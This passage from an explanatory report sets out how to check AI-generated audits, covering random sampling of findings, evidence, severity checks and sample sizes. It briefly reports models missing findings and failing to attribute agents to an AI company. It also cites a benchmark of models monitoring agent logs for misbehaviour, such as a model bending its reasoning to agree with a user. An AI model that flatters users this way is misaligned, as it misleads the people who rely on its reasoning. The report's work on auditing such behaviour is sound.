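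Those reports therefore left out much of what people had found. GPT-6 Astra covered six percentage points more of the human findings when it could write 5,000 words, so some of the omissions came from poor selection rather than poor detection. OpenAI's models were also much less likely to attribute the agents to an AI company, although the researchers found no significant sign that they were protecting OpenAI in particular. A reader who took the missing attribution as evidence that no AI company was involved would have been wrong. The score mainly measures coverage, so it can't show how many of the models' additional claims were true.

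### How to read an audit

These cases suggest a reading procedure:

1. Find out what the model examined and what it counted as a defect.
2. Ask for evidence with each finding that someone can test.
3. Check a random sample of the findings before the striking ones.
4. Find out who confirmed the findings and who assigned the severity.
5. Examine a random sample of the items that the model passed.
6. Publish the results of these checks along with the audit.

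The most useful evidence is something that could show that the finding is wrong, such as a command that should crash the program or two numbers that should agree. One flag in the study by Bianchi and colleagues claimed that a proof about graphs was invalid. A reviewer confirmed the flag by constructing two different graphs that the method couldn't tell apart, which showed that the theorem itself was false.

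A quotation is weaker evidence. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested how well 22 models found misbehaviour in answers and agent logs, with and without an instruction to quote evidence for each flag. With the instruction, the models missed fewer explicit safety violations but raised far more false alarms, perhaps because suspicious-looking text is easy to quote. The instruction helped little with subtler problems, such as a model adjusting its reasoning to agree with a user. As with labelling, it helps to read the cited passage before the model's argument.

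Readers should check the random sample first because the most striking findings aren't typical. A model that ranks its findings may put the surest ones at the top, as GPT-5 did with the planted errors, so the first few can make the whole list look better than it is. The most alarming findings may instead be the most exaggerated, so starting with them can make the list look worse than it is. After the sample, readers should still check any findings they plan to act on, starting with the most serious.

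"Confirmed" can mean that an outside expert reproduced the problem, or only that the model reread its own work, as in the report that curl received in May. A second model's agreement falls between the two. Severity needs a separate check. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the checker labeled 76 potentially substantive and the human reviewers 86, but they agreed on only 62. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves, so it makes sense to ask two people about severity.

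The published results should include the number of findings checked, how the reviewers chose them, and how many were right, with a separate figure for severity. They should also cover the number of passed items that people read, the number of defects they found there, and which version of the model and prompt produced the audit. If the findings have to stay secret for a while, hashes like Anthropic's let readers verify them later.

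### The cost of checking

An obvious objection is that all this takes as much work as doing the audit by hand. For a short audit it can. If a model lists 20 findings about one document, the reader should simply check all 20. But the sample needed to judge a long audit barely depends on its length:

| What the reader wants to know | What to check | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Are most findings right? | 30 random findings | If 25 are right, precision is probably between 66% and 93% |
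| Do the severity ratings hold? | 50 random findings rated serious | If 31 deserve the rating, the true share is probably between 48% and 74% |
| Are fewer than 3% of the passed items defective? | 100 random passed items | Yes, with 95% confidence, if none is defective |
| Are fewer than 1% defective? | 300 random passed items | Yes, with 95% confidence, if none is defective |

In the running example, checking 30 flags and 100 passed items costs 650, compared with 5,000 for reading everything. The saving is much larger for the 2,500 papers, which produced about 11,650 flags. At ten minutes each, checking every flag would take more than 1,900 hours. Checking 100 at random would take about 17 hours and measure precision to within about seven percentage points.

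The sample shows how accurate the findings are on average, but not whether any particular unchecked finding is true. Anyone correcting the papers still has to verify each reported mistake before changing anything. But that checking is part of making the corrections, and someone auditing by hand would also have had to find the mistakes.

The objection is strongest for the items the model passed. Showing that fewer than 1% of them are defective requires checking at least 300 of the 865 in the running example, and showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are defective requires checking about 3,000 in a larger collection. Planting errors takes less work, but it tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If neither is feasible, the audit can still be published as a list of leads, as long as it includes no claim about the items the model didn't flag.
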